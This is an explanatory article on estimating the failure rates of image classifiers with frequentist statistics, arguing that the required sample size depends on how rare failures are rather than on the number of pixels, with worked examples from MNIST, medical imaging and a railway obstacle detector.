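# Why frequentist reliability estimates need very large samples for images and other high-dimensional inputs

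## What a reliability estimate is, and what is claimed about images

An image classifier is a program, usually a trained neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "handwritten seven", "red light" or "person on the track". Classifiers make mistakes, and anyone who plans to depend on one will want to know how often. The usual way to estimate this is to run the classifier on pictures that people have already labelled, count the errors, and infer how often it will fail in use. Statisticians call this inference frequentist when it uses only the test results and no prior belief about the classifier.

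Some reliability researchers hold that frequentist reliability estimation works badly for images. An image consists of hundreds or even millions of numbers, so the number of possible images is enormous, and in their view a tester needs a very large sample before the results justify much confidence. Whether they are right depends largely on what the tester wants to estimate, so the definitions need to be precise.

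### Reliability as a probability

Electropedia, the international electrotechnical vocabulary, defines *reliability* as the ability to perform as required, without failure, over a given interval and under given conditions. NIST, the US standards agency, applies almost the same definition to AI systems. Engineers measure this ability differently for different systems, using failures per hour for a controller that runs all day and failures per demand for an emergency shutdown. For a classifier, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists the probability of misclassification per input as a measure.

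A trained network with fixed weights will normally give the same picture the same label every time, but its failures can still be described with probabilities because nobody can predict with certainty when they will occur. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) make this argument for software in general in *Software Reliability and Dependability*. They accept that a program that fails on an input will fail on it again until somebody removes the fault. But nobody can predict with certainty which inputs will come next, and nobody knows which untried inputs would cause a failure. (If the developers knew that, they could use the knowledge to fix the fault.)

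A failure probability is defined only for a given pattern of use. Reliability engineers call this pattern the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs a system will receive. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, described it as the specification of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, gave a systematic way to determine one.

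The profile can affect a reliability estimate as much as the program does. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and gets 86%. Both calculations are correct, but if the customer's pictures contain dogs and cats in the ratio of three to four, which is Wiesbrock's figure for Germany, the accuracy in use will be 90.7%. Either tester could have obtained this figure by weighting the results for dogs and cats in that ratio.

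Now for the quantity itself. Let I(x) equal 1 if the classifier gets image x wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let Op(x) describe how probable x is under the operational profile. The failure rate per input, λ, is then

λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

with the integral running over the whole input space. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, use this definition and call λ the *pmi*, for probability of misclassification per input. The integral suits inputs that vary continuously, in which case Op is a probability density. Where the inputs are discrete, as digital images strictly are, a sum does the same job:

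λ = Σ I(x) · Op(x)

In words: add up the probabilities of all the images that the classifier gets wrong.

Take a camera that only ever sees three pictures. Picture A is a neat 3 and makes up 90% of what arrives; picture B is a smudged 3 and makes up 9%; picture C is a 3 that looks very like an 8 and makes up the last 1%. The classifier reads A and B correctly and gets C wrong. Then

λ = 0 × 0.90 + 0 × 0.09 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.01

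and the next picture has a 1% chance of causing a failure. Had the classifier stumbled over B instead of C, λ would have been 9%. Move the original classifier to an office where C makes up a fifth of the post, and λ rises to 20% without any change to the program. In all three situations the classifier gets exactly one picture in three wrong, and that fraction tells the user nothing.

The same point has long been made about ordinary software. Zhao describes a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each show up roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that shows up every five years lowers it by 0.2.

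### From test results to an estimate

A tester has to estimate λ because nobody has a complete list of the images that a real classifier gets wrong. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) interpret λ in frequentist terms, as the value that the proportion of failures would approach in an endless sequence of inputs, each drawn independently from the operational profile. A test is a finite part of that sequence.

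Suppose the tester draws n images independently from the profile, and each has the same chance λ of causing an error. The test is then like n tosses of a lopsided coin, and the number of errors follows the binomial distribution. The probability of seeing exactly k of them is

P(k errors) = C(n, k) · λ^k · (1 − λ)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing which k of the n images go wrong. The natural guess at λ is the number of errors divided by the number of tests. Statisticians call this the point estimate, and here it is also the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of λ under which the observed result would have been most probable. Zhao and colleagues point out that the familiar accuracy score of a classifier is an estimate of just this sort. Their own classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, got 2.35% of its test images wrong, and 2.35% is a fair estimate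 of λ provided that the test images resemble those it will meet in use.

A point estimate doesn't show how far it might be from the true failure rate by chance. If the true rate is 1%, a test of 200 images will find no errors about 13% of the time, and the tester will then report an estimated failure rate of zero. Anyone who needs assurance therefore asks for an upper confidence bound as well.

Suppose the test of 200 images produces three errors, so the point estimate is 1.5%. If the true failure rate were 3.8%, a test of 200 images would produce three or fewer errors about one time in twenty, and at higher rates this would happen less often. The 95% upper confidence bound is therefore 3.8%. Over many repeated tests, a tester who calculates bounds this way will get one above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time.

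The 95% is how often the procedure produces a bound at least as large as λ. It is not the probability that λ lies below 3.8%, because frequentists treat λ as a fixed number that the tester doesn't know, and 3.8% either exceeds it or does not. Zhao makes the same distinction between a failure probability, which concerns the behaviour of the service, and confidence in a bound, which concerns the uncertainty of the assessment. In Zhao's illustrative acceptance rule for a customer-support chatbot, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a serious failure must be below 2.5%. It would be a mistake to trade one percentage against the other, because they measure different things.

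The bound also gives no information about where the errors occur. A classifier with a 1% failure rate might fail occasionally on every kind of picture, or every time on one rare kind, as the three-picture camera does, and the binomial calculation is the same in both cases.

A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the assessor believes about λ before the test. The assessor then revises it using the test results, and can therefore state the probability that λ is below 3.8%. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) preferred the Bayesian approach because it gives a single subjective probability for the event of interest and "not merely a parameter".

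The binomial model requires that the draws be independent and come from the profile that the claim is about, that the classifier stay the same throughout, and that the labels be right. Collections of images can violate the first two conditions, and adding more images of the same sort fixes neither problem. Draws can be dependent because of duplicates or batches of pictures that share a source, and Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent observations may hold far less information than 2,000 independent ones. Collections also often fail to match the profile. Developers tend to collect roughly equal numbers of each category so that the classifier learns all of them, as Zhao and colleagues note, but the categories are seldom equally common in real use.

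### How many images there are

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 greyscale pixels, each with one of 256 brightness levels. The input space therefore contains 256^784, or roughly 10^1888, possible images.

Colour increases the number of possible images further, because each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels therefore consists of 3,072 numbers, and there are 256^3072 such images, or about 10^7398. This is the format of CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs on which Zhao and colleagues also tried their method. For colour photographs of a thousand by a thousand pixels, the number of possible images has more than seven million digits.

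A computer that checked a billion images a second for a billion years would check about 3 × 10^25 of them, a negligible fraction of even the greyscale images. Most of the unchecked images would look like television static, and a sensible profile for a digit reader gives them almost no probability. They are still part of the input space, so exhaustive testing would have to include them.

Software testers already knew this. Musa and Ackerman observed in 1989 that any but the most trivial program has far more distinct combinations of inputs than anyone can test. They added that a difference of one bit among thousands may separate an input that works from one that fails. They thought a tester could "sidestep these imponderables" and still get concrete numbers by statistically sampling test cases from the operational profile. They treated the huge input space as a reason to sample, and a further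 argument is needed to show that it also makes large samples necessary.

### The claim, and what it could be about

Zhao and colleagues make this claim while introducing a new reliability model for classifiers. Their model combines the operational profile with evidence about robustness, meaning how well a classifier's answers hold up under small changes to the image. They argue that the models engineers use for traditional software are unsuitable because they leave out deep learning's lack of robustness and the high dimension of its inputs. Bayesian versions, they say, need prior knowledge that is "quite hard" to have, while frequentist versions need a large sample because of the "extremely large population size", by which they mean the space of possible pixel values. They add that this holds especially for a highly reliable classifier, where misclassifications are rare.

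Dong and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, extend the model towards practical use on robots. They repeat the complaints about priors and samples in nearly the same words but omit the remark about rare misclassifications. This leaves the size of the population as the only reason they give for the complaint about samples.

The omission matters because the original sentence combines two possible causes of a large sample, rare failures and a large population of inputs, and either can occur without the other. If picture C reached the three-picture camera once in a million times, failures would be very rare even though the population is only three pictures, while a poor classifier of colour photographs may err on one picture in five in a population of 10^7398. A tester who wants to know why the sample must be large has to consider each cause separately, and without the remark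 on rarity, only the size of the population is left to consider.

Neither group supports the sentence with a calculation or gives a figure for "large". The sentence is a remark in a preliminary section and shouldn't be judged as a theorem, but it is a definite causal claim ("due to"), and a reader who believed it might give up on ordinary testing for images altogether. Zhao has since described the matter differently. In the 2026 comparison, the entry for a classifier's estimator lists sampling, labels, distribution shift and calibration as sources of uncertainty, but not the size of the input space.

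Part of the difficulty is that the members of the "population" are images in the sentence about frequentist models, but regions elsewhere in the paper. In their closing list of unsolved difficulties, Zhao and colleagues ask how to sample small *regions* from a large population without bias, and how to build an accurate operational profile in a high-dimensional space. Both tasks differ from estimating λ, and a claim about sample size might be true of only some of the three.

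The three-picture camera example shows how they differ. One tester may want only the overall failure rate, 1%, regardless of which picture causes the failures. Another wants the failure rate in every region of the input space, however rarely images from that region appear, and so needs a separate result for picture C. A third may need the distribution of images, which the example stipulated as 90%, 9% and 1% but which in practice people have to estimate from the pictures they can collect.

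A claim can also concern the neighbourhood of a single image, meaning all the slightly altered versions of it. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between asking whether any of these versions causes an error and asking how probable an error is when the image is altered at random. A single misread version makes the answer to the first question yes, even if that version is so unlikely that it hardly affects the probability of error. Answering no requires ruling out an error on every version.

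The claim that images need very large samples could refer to any of these, and the dimension of the input may not affect them all in the same way. The cases below cover each in turn, starting with the overall failure rate of a digit classifier.

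## An ordinary test of a digit classifier

A company has bought a program that reads handwritten digits and wants to know its failure rate per input, λ. This is a single rate for all digits, with no breakdown by digit. To estimate it, the company runs the program on the 10,000 test images of MNIST and counts the errors. These are a tiny fraction of the 10^1888 possible images.

Machine-learning researchers call the result test error. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) proves that, for a classifier with two possible answers, the expected error on new data equals the failure probability.

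### A test without errors

The simplest case is a perfect score. Let p be the failure rate that the company hopes to rule out. If λ were p or higher, the program would read each image correctly with probability at most 1 − p, and it would read n independent images correctly with probability at most (1 − p)^n. The company will accept a small chance α, here 5%, that a program this bad gets through by luck. It therefore needs

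(1 − p)^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For a claim of 1 in 100, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.01005, or 298.07, so the company needs 299 images. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the answer is close to 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) applies the same formula to a program that finds cars in laser scans. It also gets 299 for 1 in 100, and it gets 2,995 for 1 in 1,000.

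| Failure rate to rule out | Images without an error, 95% confidence | Images without an error, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Lowering the claimed maximum error rate by a factor of ten requires ten times as many images, while raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

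The same formula gives an upper bound on the error rate for a test of fixed size. If a classifier makes no errors on the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000), or about 3 in 10,000. No result on that test set can support a stronger claim at 95% confidence. Smaller tests give much weaker bounds. *Classifier uncertainty*, a study of 24 published classifiers from chemistry, biology and medicine, includes a method that recognised all 26 high-purity cocaine samples in its test. The formula gives an upper bound of 10.9% on how often the method misses such a sample. The study's own Bayesian calculation puts the success rate between 89% and almost 100%, which is nearly the same result.

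A zero-failure test can also reject good classifiers. One with a true failure rate of 5 in 10,000 fails half as often as a claim of 1 in 1,000 allows, yet it would classify 2,995 images without an error only about 22% of the time.

### A test with errors

When errors do occur, the company can use the kind of bound already worked out for three errors in 200 images. Clopper and Pearson published it in 1934, and Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, describe it as the largest error rate consistent with the observed errors. For k errors on n images, the bound u is the solution of

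Σ C(n, i) · u^i · (1 − u)^(n − i) = α, summed over i from 0 to k

With k = 0 only one term remains, and the equation turns back into the zero-failure formula.

Tabik, Alvear-Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *MNIST-NET10*, combined several networks into a classifier that got only 10 of the 10,000 MNIST test images wrong, a record at the time. The estimated error rate is 0.10%, but a true rate of 0.15% is still plausible, because ten or fewer errors would then occur about 12% of the time. At a true rate of 0.17%, they would occur just under 5% of the time. The 95% upper confidence bound is therefore slightly under 0.17%, so the test does not establish that the classifier fails less than once in a thousand images. That would have required four or fewer errors.

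Each error in the test raises the number of images needed to show that the classifier meets its target. For a target failure rate of 5% at 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026) lists 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. For a target of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the numbers are 2,995, then about 4,740, 6,290 and 7,750. The tester has to set the size of the test beforehand, because adding images after every error and stopping as soon as the bound looks good enough will pass bad classifiers more than 5% of the time.

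The expected number of errors depends on how close the classifier's true error rate is to the target. Wiesbrock plans for a true rate of about half the target. For a target of 1 in 1,000, Wiesbrock's approximate interval then gives about 7,700 test cases. Priye and colleagues calculated how steeply the required number of examples rises as the true error rate approaches the target. Their target was at most 10% errors in each of 50 separate groups of inputs. For an 80% chance of certifying a group, they needed 450 examples from it if its true error rate was 5%, and 13,407 if it was 9%.

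### Measuring the rate itself

So far the company has only tried to show that λ lies below some figure. If it wants to measure λ to within, say, a tenth of its value, it needs a larger sample. The number of errors in n independent images has variance nλ(1 − λ), so the estimated failure rate has variance λ(1 − λ)/n. Take the square root and divide by λ, and the relative error e, meaning one standard deviation as a fraction of the true rate, is

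e = √((1 − λ) / (nλ))

Solving for n gives

n = (1 − λ) / (λe²)

Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100 with a relative error of 10% takes 9,900 images. A rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 99,900, and 1 in a million takes about 100 million. In each case, the tester needs to collect about a hundred errors. A program that fails on 1% of digits will produce about that many on the MNIST test, but one that fails on 0.1% will produce about ten, so its measured rate will have a relative error of 32%.

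Structural engineers use this as a rule of thumb. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) gives it as 10^(r+2) simulations for a failure probability of 10^−r, and notes that this is impractical when each simulation takes a lot of computation. A sharper analysis will not remove the need for more samples as failures become rarer. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) includes an argument that simple random sampling needs a sample size at least proportional to one over the failure probability.

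### Where the number of possible images would have to enter

These formulas contain the failure rate, the number of images tested, the number of errors and the confidence or precision the tester wants, but not the number of pixels. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015), an introduction for reliability engineers, states that the relative error of simple random sampling "does not depend on the dimension d of the input space". *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), which is about models with many inputs, also gives the 10^(r+2) rule, with no term for the number of inputs.

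The calculation doesn't use the pixels. The program classifies an image, the tester compares its answer with the label, and only the result, a 0 or a 1, enters the calculation. The same sequence of 10,000 zeros and ones would have the same statistics if it came from coin flips instead of images.

Survey statisticians do have a formula that includes the size of the population. It applies when the tester draws from a finite list, each item equally likely, and never draws the same item twice. For a list of N images the variance of the estimate is then

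λ(1 − λ)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1)

The last factor is the finite population correction. It is never above 1, so a finite population can only make the estimate more precise. If the tester checks half of a list of 20,000 images, the factor is about one half, and if the tester checks all of them, it is zero. For a sample of 10,000, the factor is 0.99999 when the population is a billion images, and it differs from 1 at about the 1,884th decimal place when the population is 10^1888 images.

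The correction also changes the zero-failure test. Suppose one in every thousand images on the list would cause an error, and the tester wants a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them.

| Images on the list | Images to test |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,588 |
| 100,000 | 2,950 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,990 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2,995 |
| 10^1888 | 2,995 |

Increasing the population from ten thousand images to every possible MNIST image adds 407 tests, and increasing it from a billion images to 10^1888 adds none. If the tester draws from an operational profile and allows repeats, as the binomial model assumes, the correction for population size disappears and the required number of tests is 2,995 for any population.

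Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method on a problem from Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points in a unit square, each given by two numbers, into two classes. A network for CIFAR10 takes photographs of 3,072 numbers each. If both networks have a failure rate of 1%, each will pass a test of 299 inputs without an error slightly less than 5% of the time. On 10,000 inputs, each will make 100 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A statistician who saw only which answers were right and wrong could not tell which network had produced them.

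It is natural to object that a network with 3,072 inputs might fail in countless tiny pockets of its input space, which no sample would ever find. It might, but λ already counts each pocket by its probability. If the pockets together make up 1% of the images that arrive in use, then 1% of random draws will land in one, whether there are two pockets or 10^500. If together they make up one part in a billion, the test will almost certainly miss them, and so will nearly everybody who uses the program. (An attacker who searches for them on purpose is no longer drawing from the operational profile.)

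So for the overall failure rate, Zhao and colleagues are wrong to blame the population size. Their other remark, about rare errors, is right and is enough to explain the large sample. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a claim of one failure in a billion runs requires roughly three billion runs without a failure, and this applies to computer programs in general. Photographs may well cost more to collect and label than points in a square, and a network may need much more training before its failure rate falls to 1%, but neither changes how many test results the company needs.

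### What the test takes for granted

All these formulas depend on the conditions of the binomial model, including independent draws from the operational profile and correct labels. They also require that nobody chose the classifier using the same test. MNIST does not fully meet any of these conditions.

Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced the MNIST digits back to the people who wrote them. The first 5,001 test images seem to be a random selection from the work of 250 high-school students. The other 4,999 came from only 48 employees of the US Census Bureau. People write their sevens much the same way each time, so a program that misreads one of a person's sevens is likely to misread others. In the extreme case, the program reads either all of a writer's digits correctly or none of them, and the independent unit is the writer. The test set then contains at most 298 units, one too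 few to support a claim of 1 in 100. The real dependence is certainly weaker, and Yadav and Bottou add that the census employees' digits are clean and contribute little to the total error. Patel and Jung face the same problem of dependence between successive frames of a recording, so they count whole recordings instead. The MNIST writers, from more than thirty years ago, also may not resemble the company's customers.

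Wrong labels also distort the estimate, and adding more images doesn't correct this. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known collections and then showed the items to human reviewers. For MNIST, the algorithm flagged 100 test images. Five people looked at each, and for 15 images, or 0.15% of the test set, fewer than three of them agreed with the given label. The figure was 0.54% for CIFAR10 and 5.83% for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The true shares may be higher, because nobody checked the images that the algorithm didn't flag.

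Imagine a program that reads every digit correctly. On MNIST it will disagree with about 15 labels, and the company will record 15 errors. The measured failure rate is 0.15% and the upper confidence bound is 0.23%, for a program that never fails. If a larger test had the same share of wrong labels, the bound would come down towards 0.15% but would not go below it. More generally, if a share ε of the labels is wrong and the program's own mistakes rarely coincide with them, then

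measured failure rate ≈ λ + ε

and ε is a floor under anything the test can show. The zero-failure test for 1 in 1,000 becomes nearly useless. With 0.15% of labels wrong, even the perfect program would get through 2,995 images without a recorded error only about 1% of the time.

The company could examine all 15 recorded errors by hand in a few minutes. This would clear the program where the label was wrong, but it would miss cases where the program and the label are wrong in the same way. The record result of Tabik and colleagues shows that such cases may occur. Their classifier disagreed with only 10 labels, so it must have agreed with at least five of the 15 labels that the reviewers did not support. But for ten of those 15, a majority of reviewers settled on a different label, and those ten may be exactly the images counted against the classifier. At this level, the score is a poor guide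 to how often the classifier is actually wrong. *Humans are very reliable agents*, an essay comparing human and machine error rates, puts the practical limit for MNIST at around 99.9% accuracy because of the size of the test set and a handful of ambiguous digits.

The remaining problem is reuse of the test set. *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2007) criticized MNIST for having no separate set for tuning, so that researchers end up "training on the testing data". Suppose 20 programs each have a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and are each tested on 2,995 images. Each has a 5% chance of a perfect score. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, so a company that reports only the best result will usually be able to report a perfect score. The remedy is to divide α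 by the number of candidates before testing begins, which for 20 candidates raises the required sample from 2,995 to 5,989 images. The required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the correction can't be calculated without that number, and nobody knows how many classifiers researchers have tried on MNIST.

Yadav and Bottou could measure the effect because they reconstructed 50,000 test digits that the makers of MNIST had prepared but never distributed. LeNet-5, a classic network, misread 0.82% of the usual test images and 1.08% of the new ones. The new result is above the upper confidence bound from the usual test, which is just under 1%, though the new result has an uncertainty of 0.1 percentage points. The error rate of the best classifier they tried rose from 0.24% to 0.32%. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. Heavy reuse of the usual test had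 therefore made the failure rates, which are what the company needs, look too low, but had barely affected comparisons between classifiers.

### Sample sizes in medical imaging

In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) studied how many cases a test needs in a field where images are large and test sets are usually small. They took 12 classification tasks, such as recognising disease in X-rays or skin photographs, and 12 segmentation tasks, in which a model outlines an organ or tumour in a scan. With 19 trained models for each kind of task, this gave 456 combinations of model and task. For each combination, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's real results and treated it as the truth. They then drew thousands of artificial test sets (usually 10,000) of a given size from this distribution and computed a confidence interval from each.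 Because they knew the true value, they could measure how wide the intervals were and how often they contained it.

The number of cases needed ran from a few dozen to several thousand. For an interval 0.1 wide, segmentation typically took about 50 cases and classification about 250. The binomial formula, which uses no information about the images, gives almost the same figure for classification, 246 images for a classifier with 80% accuracy. An interval 0.05 wide took about 250 cases for the average overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, and about 1,000 for balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. The researchers attributed the differences to the kind of problem, the task, the performance measure, the way of averaging and the method of computing the interval.

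They did not vary image size, so they did not directly test whether dimension matters. But their explanation for the gap between classification and segmentation conflicts with the claim about pixels. They point out that a classification result gives only one bit per case, right or wrong, while a segmentation score combines roughly one bit for every pixel. On that account, more pixels reduce the sample needed when the score uses them and otherwise have no effect.

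Rare classes did increase the number of cases that classification tests needed. Confidence intervals for ordinary accuracy came close to their nominal coverage with about 50 cases, while those for balanced accuracy needed three times as many. In tests of 50 cases, every combination with badly unreliable intervals for accuracy involved a collection with very unequal classes, as did 18 of the 23 for balanced accuracy. If a disease accounts for 1% of cases, a random test of 1,000 images will contain about ten examples of it. Even if a classifier gets all ten right, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 26% on its failure rate for that disease.

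## A railway camera that must almost never miss a person

Driverless trains have run on some metro lines for decades. Those lines have platform doors and secured tracks, so their designers can ignore unexpected obstacles. Ordinary railway lines are open to their surroundings, so a person, a car or a fallen tree can end up on the rails. A driverless train on these lines needs a detector that recognises obstacles early enough for the train to brake.

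*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) examines an obstacle detector for freight trains with no staff on board. It considers speeds of up to 120 km/h, because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains. A false alarm stops the train unnecessarily and delays it, but a miss, in which the detector reports a clear track when something is on it, can kill someone. The safety assessment therefore concerns the miss rate, the probability that the detector misses the next obstacle the train encounters. This is a failure rate per input, counting each whole encounter as one input.

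### From an accident rate to a miss rate

Railway safety targets are set per hour of operation. Gleirscher and colleagues allow 10^−7 dangerous misses per hour, or one in ten million hours. They consider this strict enough because a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. A single train running day and night would take about 1,140 years to reach ten million hours, but a fleet of 1,000 trains would take about 14 months.

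A detector only has a chance to miss something when an obstacle is there, so the tester has to convert the hourly target:

permitted miss rate = tolerable misses per hour / encounters per hour

Gleirscher and colleagues assume two encounters every 24 hours, including those when dense fog or a covered lens spoils the pictures. The permitted miss rate is then 10^−7 divided by 2/24, which is 1.2 × 10^−6, or about one miss per 830,000 encounters.

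The assumed number of encounters affects this result as much as the safety target does. The same target would permit a miss rate of about 1 in 1,100 on a remote line with one obstacle a year, but 1 in 200 million on a line with 20 encounters an hour. Wiesbrock describes the same step for people on the track, where a risk analysis estimates how many to expect over a given number of operating hours and the safety requirements then set the percentage that the system must detect.

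### Testing for one miss in a million

Suppose the railway rounds the requirement to one miss in a million encounters. A zero-failure test at 95% confidence then takes about 3 million independent encounters. As in the digit test, a detector with half the permitted miss rate would usually fail, so a railway that has bought a good detector will want a test that the detector is more likely to pass.

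A larger test that tolerates some misses can limit both risks. Wiesbrock gives the usual formula from power analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the chance of reaching a correct verdict. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable miss rate and p the true rate, which Wiesbrock takes to be half of p₀. The required number of encounters is

n ≥ (z₁ · √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ · √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

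Here z₁ depends on the accepted risk of rejecting the good detector, and z₂ on the accepted risk of passing a detector whose miss rate is p₀. If both risks are 5%, z₁ and z₂ are both 1.645.

For p₀ = 10^−6 and p = 5 × 10^−7, the square roots are 0.001 and 0.000707. Their sum times 1.645 is 0.002808, and its square is 7.88 × 10^−6. Dividing by (5 × 10^−7)² (2.5 × 10^−13) gives about 31.5 million encounters. In a test of that size, a detector at the permitted limit would miss about 32 obstacles and the good detector about 16, so the railway can set the pass mark at 22 misses.

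| Highest acceptable miss rate | Encounters, if the detector may miss none | Encounters, if a detector twice as good should pass 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 315,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 31.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | about 300 million | about 3.15 billion |

The calculation again does not depend on the number of pixels. But a sharper camera may well lower the true miss rate, and the railway might then pass a smaller test.

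### A separate claim for each group

A low average miss rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of people. Wiesbrock imagines a system that must miss a person at most once in 100 million encounters. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion encounters and people with dark skin once in 50 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly one in 100 million, and the system meets the requirement although it is 200 times more likely to miss a person with dark skin. Wiesbrock argues that this conflicts with the German constitution's ban on discrimination, and that the limit has to hold for each group.

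The railway then needs a separate test for each group. For a limit of 1 in 100 million, each test needs about 300 million encounters without a miss, so two groups need 600 million. If the railway collects encounters at random and one group makes up 5% of them, it has to collect 6 billion to get 300 million from that group. Wiesbrock proposes drawing each group's test cases from the operational profile restricted to that group, which keeps the total at 600 million.

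The same reasoning applies to weather, lighting and posture. Suppose the railway distinguishes four kinds of weather, three levels of light, adults from children, and standing from lying. If it makes a separate claim about each condition, it makes 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11 claims, and a single encounter with a child standing in the rain at night counts towards four of them. Claims about every combination of conditions require 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 groups, and each encounter counts towards only one. At 31.5 million encounters per group, the whole test needs about 1.5 billion encounters.

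Even that many encounters are too few to give a good detector a reasonable chance of passing. The risk of approving a detector that is unsafe for some group stays at 5%, because it would still have to pass that group's test. But a detector that is good for every group has to pass all 48 tests. If it has a 95% chance of passing each one and the results are independent, it has only a 9% chance of passing them all. To raise that chance to 95%, the railway needs about 58 million encounters per group, or 2.8 billion altogether.

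The number of combinations grows quickly in any realistic description of a railway. In Wiesbrock's model, a track consists of three to seven sections, each with a class of length, a class of curvature and a direction. With four classes of length, four of curvature and two directions, there are 32 kinds of section and 32^7, or about 34 billion, kinds of seven-section track, regardless of the camera's resolution. Adding signals, crossings and people increases the number further.

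Wiesbrock proposes drawing combinations at random according to their probability, rather than testing every one, and using the results to estimate a single overall rate. The number of combinations then has no effect on the required sample size unless the railway wants a guarantee for each combination.

### Why video frames are not separate tests

If a train's camera records 30 images a second and a person is in view for ten seconds, one encounter produces 300 images. Collecting 31.5 million images would then take 105,000 such encounters.

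But successive frames show the same person in the same clothes, in the same light and against the same background. If the detector misses the person in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent images that would carry the same information, is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where n is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames per encounter, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames from the same encounter. The formula assumes that ρ is the same for every pair of frames. If ρ is 0, the frames are independent. If ρ is 1, the detector gets either all the frames of an encounter right or all of them wrong.

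| Correlation between frames, ρ | Independent images per encounter of 300 frames |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 |

With a correlation of ρ = 0.9, the 31.5 million frames from 105,000 encounters carry as much information as about 117,000 independent images. A faster camera would barely help, because the effective number of independent images per encounter cannot exceed 1/ρ.

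The sample should also consist of encounters with people rather than individual frames. If the detector misses a person in the first frame but finds them in the second, the train may still be able to stop. The hazard is a miss that lasts too long for the train to stop, which can happen at most once per encounter. At two encounters a day, one train would take about 43,000 years to collect 31.5 million encounters, and 1,000 trains would take 43 years.

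Different encounters can also be related, for example when they happen at the same level crossing. The independent unit may then be much larger than an image, as with the writers of the MNIST digits, and there may be far fewer such units. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) treats whole categories of images as the independent units in anomaly detection, where a program looks for unusual images. For an error limit of 20%, one standard bound requires at least 60 categories, and a more optimistic calculation still requires 14. The image collections had only three or four, so none of the 960 configurations passed, and adding more images from the same categories would not have made up the shortfall.

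### Several detectors instead of one

Engineers have an answer to these enormous samples: use more than one detector. Suppose a train has two and brakes if either reports an obstacle. A person is in danger only if both detectors miss them. If each misses one person in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same person with probability

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

If the railway tests each detector separately on about 30,000 encounters and sees no misses, it has 95% confidence in each bound but only about 90% confidence that both hold. Raising the joint confidence to 95% takes about 37,000 encounters per detector, still far fewer than 300 million.

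Gleirscher and colleagues rely on this multiplication. Their design has three modules, each with two channels that have their own cameras, processors and power supplies. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. An obstacle therefore goes unnoticed only if all six channels miss it or the equipment that combines their outputs fails.

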